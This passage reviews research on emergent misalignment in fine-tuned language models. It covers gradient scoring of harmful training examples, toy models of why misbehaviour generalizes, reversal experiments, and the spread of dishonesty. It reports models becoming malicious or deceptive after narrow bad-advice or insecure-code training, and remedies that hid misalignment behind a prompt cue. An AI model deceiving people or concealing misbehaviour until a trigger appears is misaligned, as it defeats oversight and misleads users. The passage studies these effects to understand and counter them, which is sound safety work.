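Once a model is misaligned, gradients are more useful for identifying which bad examples do the most damage. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which gave it a misalignment rate of about 45%. They scored each example by how well its gradient matched a gradient that favours the model's misaligned answers over its aligned ones. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the original model on the rest, repeating each test with 12 random settings.

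Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the data lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth hardly changed it. Other models were each trained on a separate tenth of the data. The highest-scoring tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the lowest-scoring tenth produced one about 20 points below.

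The retraining shows that the scores have causal meaning, but they were computed from a model that had already gone wrong. Part of the difference may also reflect how well each set teaches the narrow behavior. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only the lowest-scoring fifth, the share of bad answers to career questions fell from about 95% to just under 80%. The rankings carried over only partly between models. For career and educational advice, two models' scores could be negatively correlated, whereas scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

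Faster methods can do about as well as gradient-based ones. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) scored examples by how strongly each activated an internal direction associated with a trait such as "evil". This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for a standard gradient method. In many of their settings, filtering by the simpler score changed the retrained model's behaviour about as much as filtering by the gradient score.

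The best forecast made before training also uses internal activity instead of gradients. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data got the most malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best, but the correlation held across many layers.

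Distance may work because it captures part of the overlap between gradients. For one token and one weight matrix, the gradient is the product of the activity *a* entering the matrix and the error signal *δ* coming back from the output. The dot product of two such gradients is

(*a*₁ · *a*₂)(*δ*₁ · *δ*₂)

If the activities have a dot product of 0.8 and the error signals have one of 0.5, the gradients have a dot product of 0.4. The gradients are perpendicular whenever the activities are, whatever the error signals. Training should therefore change the model's output less on a test prompt far from the training data, at least at first. This is overlap between training and test examples, like Fort and colleagues' stiffness for mixed pairs, not agreement within the training set.

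The format of the training data also affects misalignment, which fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice. This may be why training on insecure code causes broad misalignment less reliably than training on bad medical advice, since most of the test questions resemble requests for advice.

### Why models learn the general lesson

A model could fit the training data by giving bad advice only about finance, or writing bad code only when someone asks for code. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn to behave badly in general because that is easier to learn. In Reddy and colleagues' summary, the general solution reaches a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on the model's behaviour on the kind of text used in pretraining.

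A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a language model gives bad advice with strength 2*g* + *n* on finance questions and 2*g* on all others. The weight *g* controls a general tendency, *n* controls one confined to finance, and the factor of 2 represents a stronger general feature left over from pretraining. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent on finance examples with a target strength of 1 ends at *g* = 0.4 and *n* = 0.2. This gives a strength of 1 on finance questions and 0.8 on all others. Setting *n* to 1 and *g* to 0 would fit the data equally well without affecting other questions, but it requires a larger change to the weights.

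Now suppose the finance feature is stronger, so the strengths are *g* + 2*n* within finance and *g* outside it. Training ends at *g* = 0.2 and *n* = 0.4, which leaves a strength of only 0.2 outside finance. In both versions every training example has the same gradient, so the coherence score is 1 whether the trained behavior spreads widely or hardly at all.

Narrow solutions exist in real models. According to Paulo and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found one by adding a KL penalty, which discourages changes to the model's other predictions. In the toy model, a penalty on changes outside finance would push *g* toward 0. But Paulo and colleagues also cite David Kaczér and colleagues, who compared several defences and found that none fully kept the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one.

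Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to be enough to keep the effects of harmful training narrow. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that lower training loss usually went with more misalignment. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many different schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but stayed better aligned. The differences in alignment they found shrank as they evaluated larger samples. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. The researchers varied only the schedule, so they can't rule out narrow solutions that need a different objective.

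Schreiber and Goldstein's results complicate the claim that the general lesson is easier. They tested models at intervals during training on insecure code, and counted a checkpoint as safe if it was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe checkpoint had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so the models apparently learned the narrow skill first. However, a checkpoint counted as safe may still have been more misaligned than its counterpart, and a model may write insecure code reliably well before its training loss stops falling. In training on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping early never prevented it while preserving 90% of the task learning.

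### Undoing emergent misalignment

In one experiment, emergent misalignment was broad but not durable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a GPT-4o model that became misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The OpenAI researchers then trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps with four examples each, the misalignment rate was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice, so correct answers about health almost eliminated harmful answers on unrelated topics. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

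This is evidence that a behaviour can spread widely without lasting. But GPT-4o was well behaved before it was trained on the insecure code, so the correct answers may have reactivated its earlier training, much as a single refusal restored refusals in Zhang, He and colleagues' experiment. In that case, the original good behaviour had lasted, even though the model had stopped showing it.

The reversal was also incomplete, as a wider set of tests showed that some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which some remedies only hid the misalignment, and models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right cue.

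A later experiment raises doubts about quick reversal in general. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The experiment used one model and eight test questions, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it shows that answer length can make a reversal look faster and more lasting than it is.

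### Dishonesty can spread by itself

Models can become less honest without becoming broadly malicious. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave their models TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Of the 15 insecure-code training runs that significantly damaged truthfulness, alignment or both, eight damaged only truthfulness, two only alignment, and five both. The drop in truthfulness also correlated more strongly with learning to write insecure code (0.62 on average) than the drop in alignment did (0.07). However, TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, and a model can give a false answer because it is mistaken rather than dishonest.

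Domingues and colleagues tested directly for deception and seven other bad behaviours in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They score each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to increase. For example, a model that deceived in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards would score 0.5, because deception rose by 20 of the 40 points available. On average, deception rose in every model, though by only 0.005 in one, and it was the behaviour that changed most for nine of the 13 datasets. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, deception scored 0.425, while the average over all eight behaviours was 0.079.

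The misalignment rate on the standard test, Betley and colleagues' eight questions, explained 79% of the variation in hostility toward humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. A study that checks gradient measures against those questions could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about dishonesty. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so differences between individual results may partly be due to chance.

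Other work confirms that dishonesty can appear where broad misalignment doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that adding 1% misaligned examples to ordinary training data lowered honesty by more than 20%. With 2% misaligned data, a Qwen 2.5 model had a deception rate of 22.8%, compared with 18.9% for a control. However, a Llama 3.1 model showed no clear increase until the misaligned share reached about 30%.

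### Does honesty training generalize and last?

There is less evidence on training models to be more honest. A useful test of how broadly this training affects a model is whether general examples of honesty make it open about topics it has learned to censor. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes this experiment with Chinese Qwen models. Many of the training examples had a system prompt that encouraged dishonesty, followed by an honest answer.

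The results depended heavily on the source of the answers. Ordinary Alpaca data, which doesn't specifically teach honesty, produced high honesty scores. A version of Alpaca with answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, produced scores close to those without training. The original answers may have taught the models different political values instead of a general rule about honesty. Refusals that share an opening phrase have a similar problem.

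Another approach is to train a model against a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that this improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model's score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, while its general abilities stayed close to their original level. But the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest MASK score among those that kept at least 95% of the original abilities, so the improvement on a fresh test of deception might be smaller.

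*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset made models much less likely to admit when they didn't know an answer. Probes of the fine-tuned models' internal activity could still identify which questions they could answer, so the models had kept this information but stopped acting on it. About 60 steps of honesty training reversed much of the decline. Honesty, like refusal, was easy to suppress and fairly easy to restore, but the experiment doesn't show whether the restored honesty would survive another round of ordinary training.

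A limited search found no study that measured gradient agreement for honesty data, though one may exist. Results for refusals may not apply to honesty, and good honesty data might even have lower agreement than bad data.

To see why, suppose a model's tendency to say "I don't know" is *b* + *wu*, where *u* is an internal signal equal to 1 for questions it can't answer and −1 for questions it can. The target is 1 for the first kind and −1 for the second. Both weights start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradients with respect to (*b*, *w*) are

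(−1, −1) for a question it can't answer and (1, −1) for one it can.

If the training data contain only unanswerable questions, all the gradients are identical and the coherence score is 1. Training ends with both weights, *b* and *w*, at 0.5. On questions the model can answer, its tendency to say "I don't know" is 0 instead of −1, so it hesitates when it should answer. If half the questions are answerable, the gradients for *b* cancel and the coherence score falls to 0.5, but the model learns *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, which is the correct rule for both kinds of question.

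A useful measurement would therefore calculate agreement separately for questions the model can and can't answer.
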